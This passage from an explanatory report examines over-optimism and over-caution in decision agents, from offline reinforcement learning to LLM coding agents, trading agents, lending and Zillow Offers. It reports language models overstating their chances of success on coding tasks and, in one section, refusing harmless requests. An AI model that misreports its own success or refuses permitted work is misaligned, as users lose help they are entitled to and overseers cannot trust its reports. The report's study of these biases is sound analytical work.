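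*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers accept some underestimation, which may slow learning, because overestimation can steer the agent towards actions that only seem valuable. This trade-off makes sense while the agent is still learning, but once training ends, an agent that undervalues a good option will keep passing it over.

### Setting the degree of pessimism

Robust optimisation makes the degree of pessimism explicit. The engineer defines an uncertainty set, the possibilities the decision should allow for, and picks the option whose worst case in that set is least bad. Sentenac and colleagues describe this as pessimism under another name and note that it is widely used in inventory and pricing.

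A larger set gives more protection at a higher price. Applied to rewards, a formula that Kumar and colleagues give in an appendix puts the lowest average in the set at about

observed average − √(2δ × variance / number of results),

where δ is the size of the set. The square root of the variance divided by the number of results is the standard error, so this is the same as subtracting √(2δ) standard errors. Making the set four times as large doubles the markdown.

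| Size of set (δ) | Standard errors subtracted | A's score | B's score | Choice | Chance that an option is worth at least its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | B | 50% |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 9.75 | Tie | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | A | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 | A | 98% |

The last column assumes normal errors and an option specified in advance. Once A has overtaken B, a larger set doesn't change the choice between them, but it can still lead to a worse choice when there are other options. If a third option is guaranteed to return 9.2, an agent with δ = 2 prefers it to A and loses 0.8 in expected value.

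Engineers also have to decide whether a pessimistic agent should plan for the worst possible world or compare the worst case of each action. Suppose a risky action is worth 10.1 in world A and 0 in world B, while a safe action is worth 10 in A and 10.3 in B. An agent that plans for the world with the lower best value assumes A and takes the risky action. An agent that compares the worst case of each action takes the safe one, giving up at most 0.1 to avoid a possible loss of 10.3. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses an example of this kind to show that pessimism about values can lead to worse decisions than pessimism about policies.

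Developers often set the degree of pessimism by hand. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its pessimism setting at 1 in every test and gradually reduces the pessimistic policy's distance from the learned one to zero during training, because a better-trained agent needs less pessimism. Others try to make a heavy penalty unnecessary. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use several logged steps at a time instead of one. They report less excessive pessimism and results at least as good as those of the policy that produced the log. *B3C* (2025) caps the values used in training at the best total reward in the log, which removes absurdly high values without lowering the rest.

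The recent work supports less pessimism when the log is large, when it contains mostly poor decisions, or when the agent will keep learning for a long time, but it doesn't give a level of pessimism that works everywhere. An organisation can't find the right level from the log either, because the log has few or no results for the options that the penalty rules out. But it can run the agent with and without the penalty and list the decisions that change. In the example, the penalty replaces B with A at an estimated loss of 1 per decision, and live trials of B would show whether that loss is real.

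## Optimism and caution in language-model agents

Engineers choose how pessimistic to make a program trained on a fixed log, but nobody sets a large language model's optimism or caution as directly. Researchers therefore have to measure it by experiment. Many have used coding tasks, because automated tests can check whether the code works. On these tasks, models predict that they will succeed far more often than they do. However, many models lean towards caution when offered bets with known odds.

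### Predicting success before starting

The contract experiment in the first section is one of three that Barkan and colleagues published in December 2025. In another, they showed models 1,140 short Python tasks, asked them to estimate their percentage chance of solving each one, and then had them attempt the tasks. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

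Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Most models still predicted a higher chance of success on tasks they could solve than on tasks they couldn't. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated themselves less, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

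This test was run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons first can solve a short task before giving its estimate. So the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

### Nine contracts in a row

The contracts paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues drew half of them from tasks that all the models could solve and half from tasks that none could, so accepting every contract or none would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model received feedback on whether its code had passed.

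GPT 4.1's predictions hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth onwards, and made more money, but it got no better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

Suppose a model estimates a chance of success above 80% for 35 of 50 solvable tasks and 20 of 50 unsolvable ones, and between 60% and 80% for the rest. If it accepts everything above 50%, it takes all 100 contracts and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 80%, it earns 35 − 20 = $15. The model could partly distinguish solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but its estimates were so inflated that every task was above the 50% cut-off.

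Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational, given their stated chances of success. To test this, they worked out how much each model seemed to value each level of profit. If u(w) is the value of having earned w dollars so far, a model at its cut-off probability p is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model that has earned nothing accepts only contracts with a stated chance above 70%. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, the formula gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. The model therefore acts as though losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as gaining a dollar is good.

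The researchers counted a model as rational if it applied a consistent cut-off and valued more profit above less. Any cut-off between 0 and 100% meets the second condition, because it produces a u that rises with profit. So "rational" here means only that the models applied a consistent cut-off. The required answer format probably made this easier, because it put the probability and the decision on the same line.

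A high cut-off may not reflect risk aversion either. If a model has repeatedly stated an 80% chance of success and failed half the time, it should treat its own 80% as about 50%. The prompt encouraged this correction by describing failures on accepted contracts as evidence of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probability may not be the one that guides the decision. If it isn't, a model that looks risk-averse may instead be acting on a lower, corrected probability.

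In either case, correcting only a model's stated probabilities could make it turn down profitable contracts, just as correcting the over-optimistic lending agent's scores in the first section made it refuse good borrowers.

### Estimates during and after longer tasks

Many agents work for minutes or hours, using tools such as a command line, and could revise their estimates of success as they work. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and had to estimate its chance of success after every call.

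All the Claude Sonnet models became more over-optimistic on average as they learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less over-optimistic. The Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates for repairs that later succeeded, but then slowly raised them for repairs that failed too. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

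In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which required changes to four files on average. Each model assessed its own work, but during the assessment it could only read the files, not run tests. The table shows the average estimates.

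| Model | Actual success rate | Before starting | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After finishing | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Both studies count a task as failed if the code fails the automated tests, so a test that wrongly rejects good code makes a model look more over-optimistic than it is. But the models' estimates after finishing were 34 to 55 points too high. For wrong rejections to explain gaps that large, they would have to account for about half of the failures or more.

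The estimates fell during the work. GPT-5.2-Codex's were 32 points too high at the 25% mark and 12 points too high at the 75% mark. Kaddour and colleagues call this falling confidence "cold feet" and found it mostly uninformative, because the estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC for telling the two apart stayed at about 0.53, barely better than chance.

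Claude Opus 4.5's estimate fell to 10 points below the true success rate, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). It fell on 97% of tasks, so a manager who stopped every task with a falling estimate would have lost at least 24 of Claude's 27 successes. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

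Claude's average estimate went back up to 61% once the work was finished. The same model was therefore over-cautious partway through the tasks and over-optimistic soon after finishing them, so neither bias is a fixed trait of the model. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. The mid-task prompt asked about signs of confusion, while the later one asked whether a finished patch (a set of code changes) was correct. Wording may also explain why Claude's estimates fell here but rose in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, who simply asked the model for its chance of success while it was working.

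### Asking the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also had models search a finished patch for bugs before estimating its chance of being correct. This lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves average accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about any particular patch. The researchers therefore compared how much the estimates changed for good patches and for bad ones.

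Prompting GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). Applying a standard recalibration formula to the original estimates instead cut the average gap between stated and observed success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points with the bug-finding prompt. But the original estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the recalibrated ones are probably mostly near 35% and would be little help in choosing which patches to accept.

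For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. Claude's AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that the search found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. One model initially gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that looked sensible but in fact failed. When told to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and it lowered its estimate to 25%.

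The search raised the cost of an assessment from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, and all three models still overestimated their success by at least 20 points.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models are over-optimistic because they favour their own work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The average estimates were too high whichever model wrote the patches and whichever rated them, so self-preference cannot be the main cause. However, this test covered only 25 tasks.

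They suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes a model overlook how hard the task was. All three models did distinguish successes from failures slightly better before starting than after seeing the finished patch, but these differences could be due to chance. Another possible cause is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Neither study tested this, because neither trained any models.

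There seems to be no comparable test of models released since mid-2026. The trend among Claude models gives some reason to expect newer ones to be less over-optimistic, but the GPT and Llama results do not.

### Trading agents in rising and falling markets

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) report both over-optimism and over-caution in the same agents. They tested FinMem and FinAgent, two published systems that use language models such as GPT-4o to read prices and news and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share.

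The developers of these agents had tested them for six months on five or six shares. Li, Kim and colleagues repeated part of this test and measured the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by the volatility of returns. FinMem's developers had reported a ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares, but the repeated test gave 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o.

The researchers then tested the agents on S&P 500 shares between 2004 and 2024, including those of companies that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. The language models may have seen some of this history in training, which should have helped them.

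To compare market conditions, Li, Kim and colleagues classified each calendar year as bull if the index rose by at least 20%, bear if it fell by at least 20%, and sideways otherwise.

| Strategy | Average Sharpe ratio, bull years | Average Sharpe ratio, bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. The agents did badly in both conditions, but the Sharpe ratio is a poor measure of caution. If an investor moves half their money from shares to a safe account that pays interest, their return above the safe rate and their volatility both halve, so the ratio stays the same. Simply holding fewer shares would therefore not have cut the bull-year ratio from 0.61 to 0.12. Bad timing and trading costs could have, and FinMem spent five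 to nine times as large a proportion on commissions as FinAgent.

Negative ratios are even harder to interpret. If two strategies each return 5 percentage points less than the safe rate, the one with 20% volatility gets a ratio of −0.25 and the one with 10% volatility gets −0.50. The steadier strategy looks worse, so FinMem's −0.97 does not show that it took more risk.

Beta is a better measure of risk-taking. It measures how strongly a strategy's returns move with the market, and an index fund has a beta of 1. When the agents traded shares that had recently done well, FinAgent's beta was 0.76 and FinMem's was 0.52. This supports the claim that they were cautious overall, but we would need separate betas for the years when the market fell to show that they were too aggressive then.

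The study also has very little evidence from falling markets. By its definition, 2008 appears to be the only bear year in the period, because the index fell slightly less than 20% in 2022. The paper says that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in bear markets, but by its own figures FinAgent did worse. The study is good evidence that these agents traded badly, but much weaker evidence that they took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

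### Risk preferences and safety training

A trading agent's results depend on both its forecasts and its attitude to risk. Researchers can isolate its attitude to risk by telling it the odds. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models how much of $10 they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double their stake or lose it. The expected profit is zero, so a model that invests nothing gives up no profit on average.

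An expanded version of the study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), covers 50 models and uses a bet in which each dollar staked has a 33% chance of winning $2.50 and a 67% chance of being lost. The average gain is about 16 cents per dollar, so a risk-neutral agent would stake all $10. Some models always did, while others staked little or nothing. Each model's answers were fairly stable across tasks and amounts, but models from the same family could differ a lot. If a company builds a system around one model's attitude to risk, an update could therefore change that attitude.

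Models with higher safety ratings tended to be more cautious. To test whether safety training causes this, Ouyang and colleagues further trained the open model Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three kinds of example, it gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time, and telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change. In the later version of the paper, they trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral in the same way. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%.

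The training also changed the models' forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and score how much the companies would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after training on harmlessness and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. Training on a single quality made the scores better at predicting actual investment, but after training on all three, the scores alone no longer predicted it reliably.

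These experiments provide evidence that this kind of training makes models more cautious, but the reason is still conjecture. One suggestion is that models learn to refuse harmful requests and then treat any risk in the same way. But training on helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the investment scores, so refusal cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps almost any training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant has this effect. Developers of commercial models use different data and methods, so their training may have a larger or smaller effect than the training in these experiments.

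Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found Claude more risk-seeking and GPT and Gemini more risk-averse, whereas Barkan and colleagues found every model risk-averse, including Claude. *Rationality Check!* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5 and found them far more concerned than people about moral and health risks. They were also extremely concerned about other kinds of risk, even those of extreme sports. Yet they often showed less concern than people when it came to taking risks, so how a model judges a risk can differ from how it acts.

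*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026) compares how dangerous a situation seems to a model or person with how boldly they act. Six models and 100 people completed three simulated tasks, including navigation and investment, rating the risk in each before choosing what to do. As the title indicates, only some of the models had a consistent attitude to risk.

### Favouring inaction

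Caution can also mean preferring to do nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a moral rule to prevent a greater harm. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people.

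A second study, with 490 people, found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant acting or not acting. Researchers can separate this bias from the bias towards inaction by asking each question both ways. Suppose a model favours acting in 20% of dilemmas when "yes" means acting, and in 50% when "no" means acting. The average, 35%, shows how far the model leans towards inaction, and the 30-point gap shows the effect of the wording. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also had both biases in more realistic dilemmas, while the people had neither.

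Such results may depend on how the questions are worded. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. Cheung and colleagues asked questions both ways, which deals with one wording effect but not all others.

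Favouring inaction is over-cautious only if acting would have served the objective better, and people disagree about that in moral dilemmas. Ordinary business decisions are easier to judge. If an agent recommends one action when asked "Should we reorder?" and another when asked "Should we hold off on reordering?", at least one recommendation is wrong.

### Refusing harmless requests

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a program that has frozen. Even a low rate of these false alarms adds up because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It will refuse about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one it refuses. This is better than answering everything only if answering a harmful request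 does at least 21 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one.

Developers don't see what people would have done with the answers they were refused, so over-refusal has the same selective-labels problem as lending. Complaints reveal some mistaken refusals, but many users will rephrase the request or give up instead of complaining.

The way developers word their questions to human labellers could also make assistants refuse too many requests. Question wording made the models trained to judge school meals and online comments too strict, but those models classified items rather than answering requests, so this explanation is only a conjecture.

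## Organisational causes: incentives, blame and growth targets

The people who run a decision agent choose its targets, set its thresholds and decide which of its mistakes matter. Their biases and incentives can therefore affect its decisions even if its learning method is sound.

### Bold forecasts and timid choices

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat each decision as unique. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they ignore how similar plans turned out. It also makes their choices too cautious, because they ignore the other risks they will take, whose gains and losses would partly cancel out.

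Suppose a company plans to open a warehouse in 12 months. The plan has six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, and every step that slips adds four months. The chance that nothing slips is 53%, so 12 months is the most likely result. But the average is 14.4 months, because steps can finish late but not early. A manager who works through the plan will forecast 12 months, while one who looks up how long earlier warehouses took, a method called reference-class forecasting, will forecast about 14.

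Suppose 20 managers at the company each have a project with an even chance of earning 2 million or losing 1 million. Each project is worth 0.5 million on average. But a manager who treats a loss as 2.3 times as bad as an equal gain will turn it down, because the possible gain would have to exceed 2.3 million to outweigh the possible loss. If all 20 managers do this, the company forgoes an expected 10 million in total. If it accepted every project and the results were independent, it would have only about a 6% chance of losing money overall.

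The two errors partly offset each other. A manager who overestimates the chance of success by 10 percentage points would put the project's 50% chance at 60% and accept it. Correcting only the forecast would make this manager reject a good project. Even with the optimistic forecasts, the manager turns down projects that have a true chance of success between about 33% and 43%, although they are worth taking on average.

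Kahneman and Lovallo drew on psychological research and presented the effects on organisations as possible implications. But managers could make an agent too optimistic by giving it sales forecasts taken from business plans, or too cautious by telling it to add a safety margin to every decision. The designers in the first section who counted a loan loss of 90 as 150 added such a margin. A lender with thousands of loans gains little from the margin unless many borrowers default together, and it can address that danger more directly by limiting its total lending to similar borrowers.

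### Misstatement and blame

Some forecasts are deliberately optimistic. Managers who need approval for a project may overstate its benefits or understate its costs. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation.

Suppose one manager honestly values a project at 10, while another claims 12 for a project worth 8. The company picks the second project. If it notices that claims are usually too high and marks them all down by a fifth, it compares 8 with 9.6 and still picks the second, which gives the honest manager a reason to exaggerate too.

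Better data won't correct a forecast that a manager has knowingly exaggerated. To detect exaggeration, the company can compare the forecasts managers make to win approval with those they make afterwards for their own use, such as staffing plans. Honest optimism should appear in both, so a more optimistic forecast in the proposal suggests deliberate exaggeration. An agent trained on old proposals will learn the exaggeration in them.

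Blame usually pushes decisions towards caution. When a borrower defaults, the lender can see how much it lost and who approved the loan, but it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Employees who are blamed only for defaults will therefore want a lower limit on default risk than the lender should.

In the loan example, suppose the manager of the lending agent is penalised for each default, and the penalty feels as bad as losing another 100. The manager will want to lend only when 10 × (1 − p) exceeds 190 × p, so the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. If the lender instead pays the manager a growth bonus of 5 for every loan, repaid or not, the threshold rises to 15%. On the 20,000 applicants from the first section, either change cuts the expected profit from 50,000 to 37,500, before any bonuses. But the default rate is 2.5% under the penalty and 7.5% under the bonus, so the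 bonus is more likely to attract complaints.

Outsiders sometimes blame a company for caution, as the shareholder who sued Upstart did. Upstart had published the percentage of applications it converted into loans, so investors could see it fall.

These pressures can affect several parts of a system.

| Part of the system | How it can cause over-optimism | How it can cause over-caution |
|---|---|---|
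| Target | The company rewards staff for the number of loans made or homes bought | The company judges staff on the default rate alone |
| Threshold | Managers relax the threshold to meet a growth target | Managers add a safety margin to every decision |
| Data | The agent learns from exaggerated proposals | Staff record every loss but not the good cases they refused |
| Acceptance test | The team that wants to launch the agent tests it only on a good year | A new version must have no more defaults than the old one |

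An acceptance test based on default rates can block an improvement. It would stop a lender from replacing the first section's over-cautious agent with the unbiased one, which earned more but had a higher default rate.

### Choosing a biased AI to keep people attentive

An organisation might prefer a biased system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an employee who puts less effort into decisions when an AI is likely to get them right.

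In their model, an organisation has to choose a project. One project is best for the organisation, another is the employee's favourite, and a bad one makes a blind choice worse than choosing nothing. The AI discovers what the projects are worth with probability E, and the employee does so with probability e, which increases with effort. If the employee makes the final decision, the organisation gets on average

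e × value of the employee's favourite + (1 − e) × E × value of the AI's recommendation.

The employee picks the favourite when they know which project it is, and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one.

Suppose the employee's favourite is worth 90 to the organisation, and the organisation's own favourite is worth 100. The employee gains 0.6 from their own favourite and 0.48 from the organisation's, and an effort of e reduces the employee's payoff by e²/2. Without an AI, the employee's best choice is e = 0.6. If an accurate AI finds the organisation's favourite half the time, the employee has less to gain from investigating, because they would get 0.48 half the time anyway. The best choice of e falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.36.

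If the AI instead recommends a project worth 80 to the organisation and only 0.12 to the employee, the employee works harder to avoid having to accept it, and e rises to 0.54.

| Arrangement | Employee's chance of finding the values (e) | Average value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 54.0 |
| Accurate AI, AI decides | 30% | 63.5 |
| Accurate AI, employee decides | 36% | 64.4 |
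| Biased AI, employee decides | 54% | 67.0 |

The biased AI gives worse recommendations, but the organisation does better because it needs them less often. Athey and colleagues call such an AI antagonistic. They also show that, for the same reason, an organisation may prefer a less accurate AI even when a more accurate one is available.

The benefit depends entirely on how the employee responds. If e stayed at 0.36, the biased AI would reduce the average value from 64.4 to 58.0. For the bias to help, the employee has to know about it, dislike what the AI recommends and have time to investigate. The model is purely theoretical, so we can't learn from it how strongly real employees respond.

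In this model, a "biased" agent recommends what the employee dislikes, whether or not it is over-optimistic or over-cautious. An over-optimistic lending agent might be biased in this sense if the credit officer fears blame for defaults. If the lender later gave the officer ten times as many cases, the officer would have less time to check each one and would let more of the agent's bad loans through.

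### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers went from offering too little for homes to offering too much within a year. Zillow, an American property website, started the business in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them, using algorithms to help set its prices.

In Zillow Group's third-quarter earnings call (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had wanted to be a market maker rather than bet on house prices. It therefore aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. Investors who sued the company claimed that it also wanted to grow to 5,000 purchases a month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary of their claims in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022).

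By these standards, Zillow was over-cautious in early 2021 and offered too little for homes. In the second quarter, it made 5.76% before interest on the homes it sold, or about $22,000 on a $387,000 home, its average selling price in the following quarter. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said on the call that Zillow's forecasts had not kept up with rising house prices. In the two quarters before it allegedly began adding to its offers, Zillow bought an average of only 1,823 homes a quarter.

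In February 2021, Zillow began using its automated valuation as an initial offer in some markets, which removed a pricing expert from that step. In June, it launched a new version of the valuation that it said reacted faster to the market. Parker confirmed that Zillow had decided to speed up its purchases after seeing its first-quarter results.

The investors allege that managers also raised offers through a programme called Project Ketchup. They say that between about June and August, Zillow added an average of 4–8% to the prices its algorithm and analysts had chosen. This account relies heavily on anonymous former employees and on press reports that quote other anonymous employees. One former analyst said he could not change the additions, and others said their warnings about overpaying had no effect. Zillow argued in court that these additions were no different from other adjustments to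 its pricing models.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. On 2 November, the company announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In its results, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected a further $240–265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. The $304 million is equivalent to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, though it also allows for selling costs.

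### Why Zillow overpaid

Barton blamed forecasting. Zillow had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and it had made large errors in both directions. A model that reacts late to changes would make such errors. Suppose it always predicts that prices will rise as fast as they did last quarter. If quarterly growth goes from 2% to 5%, the forecast is 3 percentage points too low. If growth then drops back to 2%, the next forecast is 3 percentage points too high. The same fault makes the company over-cautious when price growth speeds up and over-optimistic when price growth slows down.

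The market did slow. Parker said prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, the economist Ali Wolf says the pandemic "broke our models" and Zillow's difficulties were no great surprise. However, RISMedia reports that Zillow's rival Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, and it did not close. This is only weak evidence against blaming the market, since a company can buy many homes at bad prices.

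Adverse selection probably added to the losses, because owners were more likely to accept when Zillow had overvalued their homes. Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. But the company faced the same problem when it was making 5.76%, so adverse selection alone can't explain the change.

Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied growth of 27% a year since each home's previous sale, while local prices had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. The bank suggested that Zillow might be buying speculative homes. These growth rates are hard to compare, though, because some previous owners may have renovated, and if a home last sold in 2020, most of the period since then was a boom.

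If the alleged additions to offers were made, management pressure could have contributed roughly 30–75% of Zillow's swing from profit to loss. Zillow expected to go from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to a loss of 5–7% in the fourth, a change of about 11–13 points, and the alleged additions were 4–8%. If prices had kept rising as before, adding 4% would have cut the profit to about 1.8%, which was within Zillow's target range, so the first increases may have been a reasonable correction. Adding 8% would have led to a loss of about 2% even without a slowdown.

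Zillow was also buying too quickly to learn from its results. If a home took four months to resell, Zillow would not have known how a June purchase turned out until October, after it had bought another 9,680 homes. One former employee doubted that Zillow removed the additions even once purchases had caught up with its plan. The court in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) also summarises an allegation that Zillow cut contractors' pay and that many of them then turned down work, which left more homes waiting for renovation. Zillow blamed the delays on shortages of labour and supplies, and on its own overestimate of how fast it could expand.

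Most likely, slow forecasts first made Zillow over-cautious, and its managers then raised offers too far just as price growth was falling. How much the managers are to blame depends on the former employees' accounts, which no trial has tested. In December 2022 the judge allowed most of the investors' case to proceed, but at that stage he had to assume their factual allegations were true. In August 2024 he let them sue as a group. Zillow appealed, and the law firm Kessler Topaz reported that the case was on hold during the appeal. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

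Barton said Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it needed to become much larger to be reliably profitable, and bad forecasts at that size could have endangered the whole company. Buying more homes spreads the risk only when the forecast errors are independent. If the forecast for each home is typically off by 10%, independent errors would average out to only about 0.1% over 10,000 homes. But a slowdown in the housing market affects most homes at once, and a shared error of 5% stays at 5% however many homes the company buys. Barton was therefore right that growth would not have removed the risk, and closing the business was not necessarily the excessive caution that Kahneman and Lovallo describe. Better forecasts might have made the business safe, but this is hard to know because Zillow stopped buying homes and so, as in the hot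 stove effect, stopped collecting the results that could have shown it.

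## Whether human reviewers correct the bias or add their own

Many organisations let staff override an agent by replacing its decision. An override can correct the agent's bias, but reviewers have their own biases and face the same pressures as the managers in the previous section.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the lender's agent understates every default risk by 3 percentage points, and the lender averages the agent's estimate with a loan officer's before applying the 10% threshold. If the officer overstates every risk by 3 points, the errors cancel and the lender earns the full 50,000 on its 20,000 applicants. If the officer's estimates are accurate, the average is 1.5 points too low and the lender earns 1,125 less. If the officer also understates every risk by 3 points, the lender earns 4,500 less, the same as without the review.

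The cautious officer is useful only while the agent is over-optimistic, and would cost the lender 1,125 if engineers corrected the agent.

A reviewer also has to pursue the organisation's objective. A loan officer who fears blame for defaults may refuse a borrower even after correctly estimating the risk of default at 8%.

To improve particular decisions, rather than shift all of them by the same amount, a reviewer needs information the agent lacks. Even then, the information has to outweigh the noise that the reviewer adds. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele state the condition for forecasts in a web appendix. If e is the error in the algorithm's forecast and c is the reviewer's change, the variance of the final error is

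Var(e) + Var(c) + 2 × Cov(e, c).

The reviewer reduces this variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half of Var(c). So when a reviewer raises a forecast by 100, demand must average more than 50 above the original forecast. If it turns out only 40 above, the reviewer was right about the direction but has replaced a forecast that was 40 too low with one that is 60 too high.

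### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand with software often let staff change the forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. Staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average. At the three companies that weren't retailers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

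Lowering a forecast helped far more than raising one. Over a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, because sales came in below the original forecast. If staff had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

The 20-point figure may exaggerate the harm, because percentage errors penalise high forecasts more than low ones. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 equals average sales but has an average percentage error of 67%, while a forecast of 50 has an average percentage error of 33%. The number of increases in the wrong direction doesn't depend on percentages, so it is better evidence of optimism.

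Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest this is because staff make large changes only when they have a good reason, since senior managers will notice if one goes wrong.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not the most likely level of sales. The newsvendor should do roughly the same, so some of the increases were probably sensible. However, nobody had worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and the staff still called their figures forecasts. An ordering agent that treated these figures as expected sales might add its own safety margin and order too much.

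Later evidence is no more encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Staff changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, and upward changes were again more likely than downward ones to make forecasts worse. There was little evidence that staff made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for the staff's bias did improve them.

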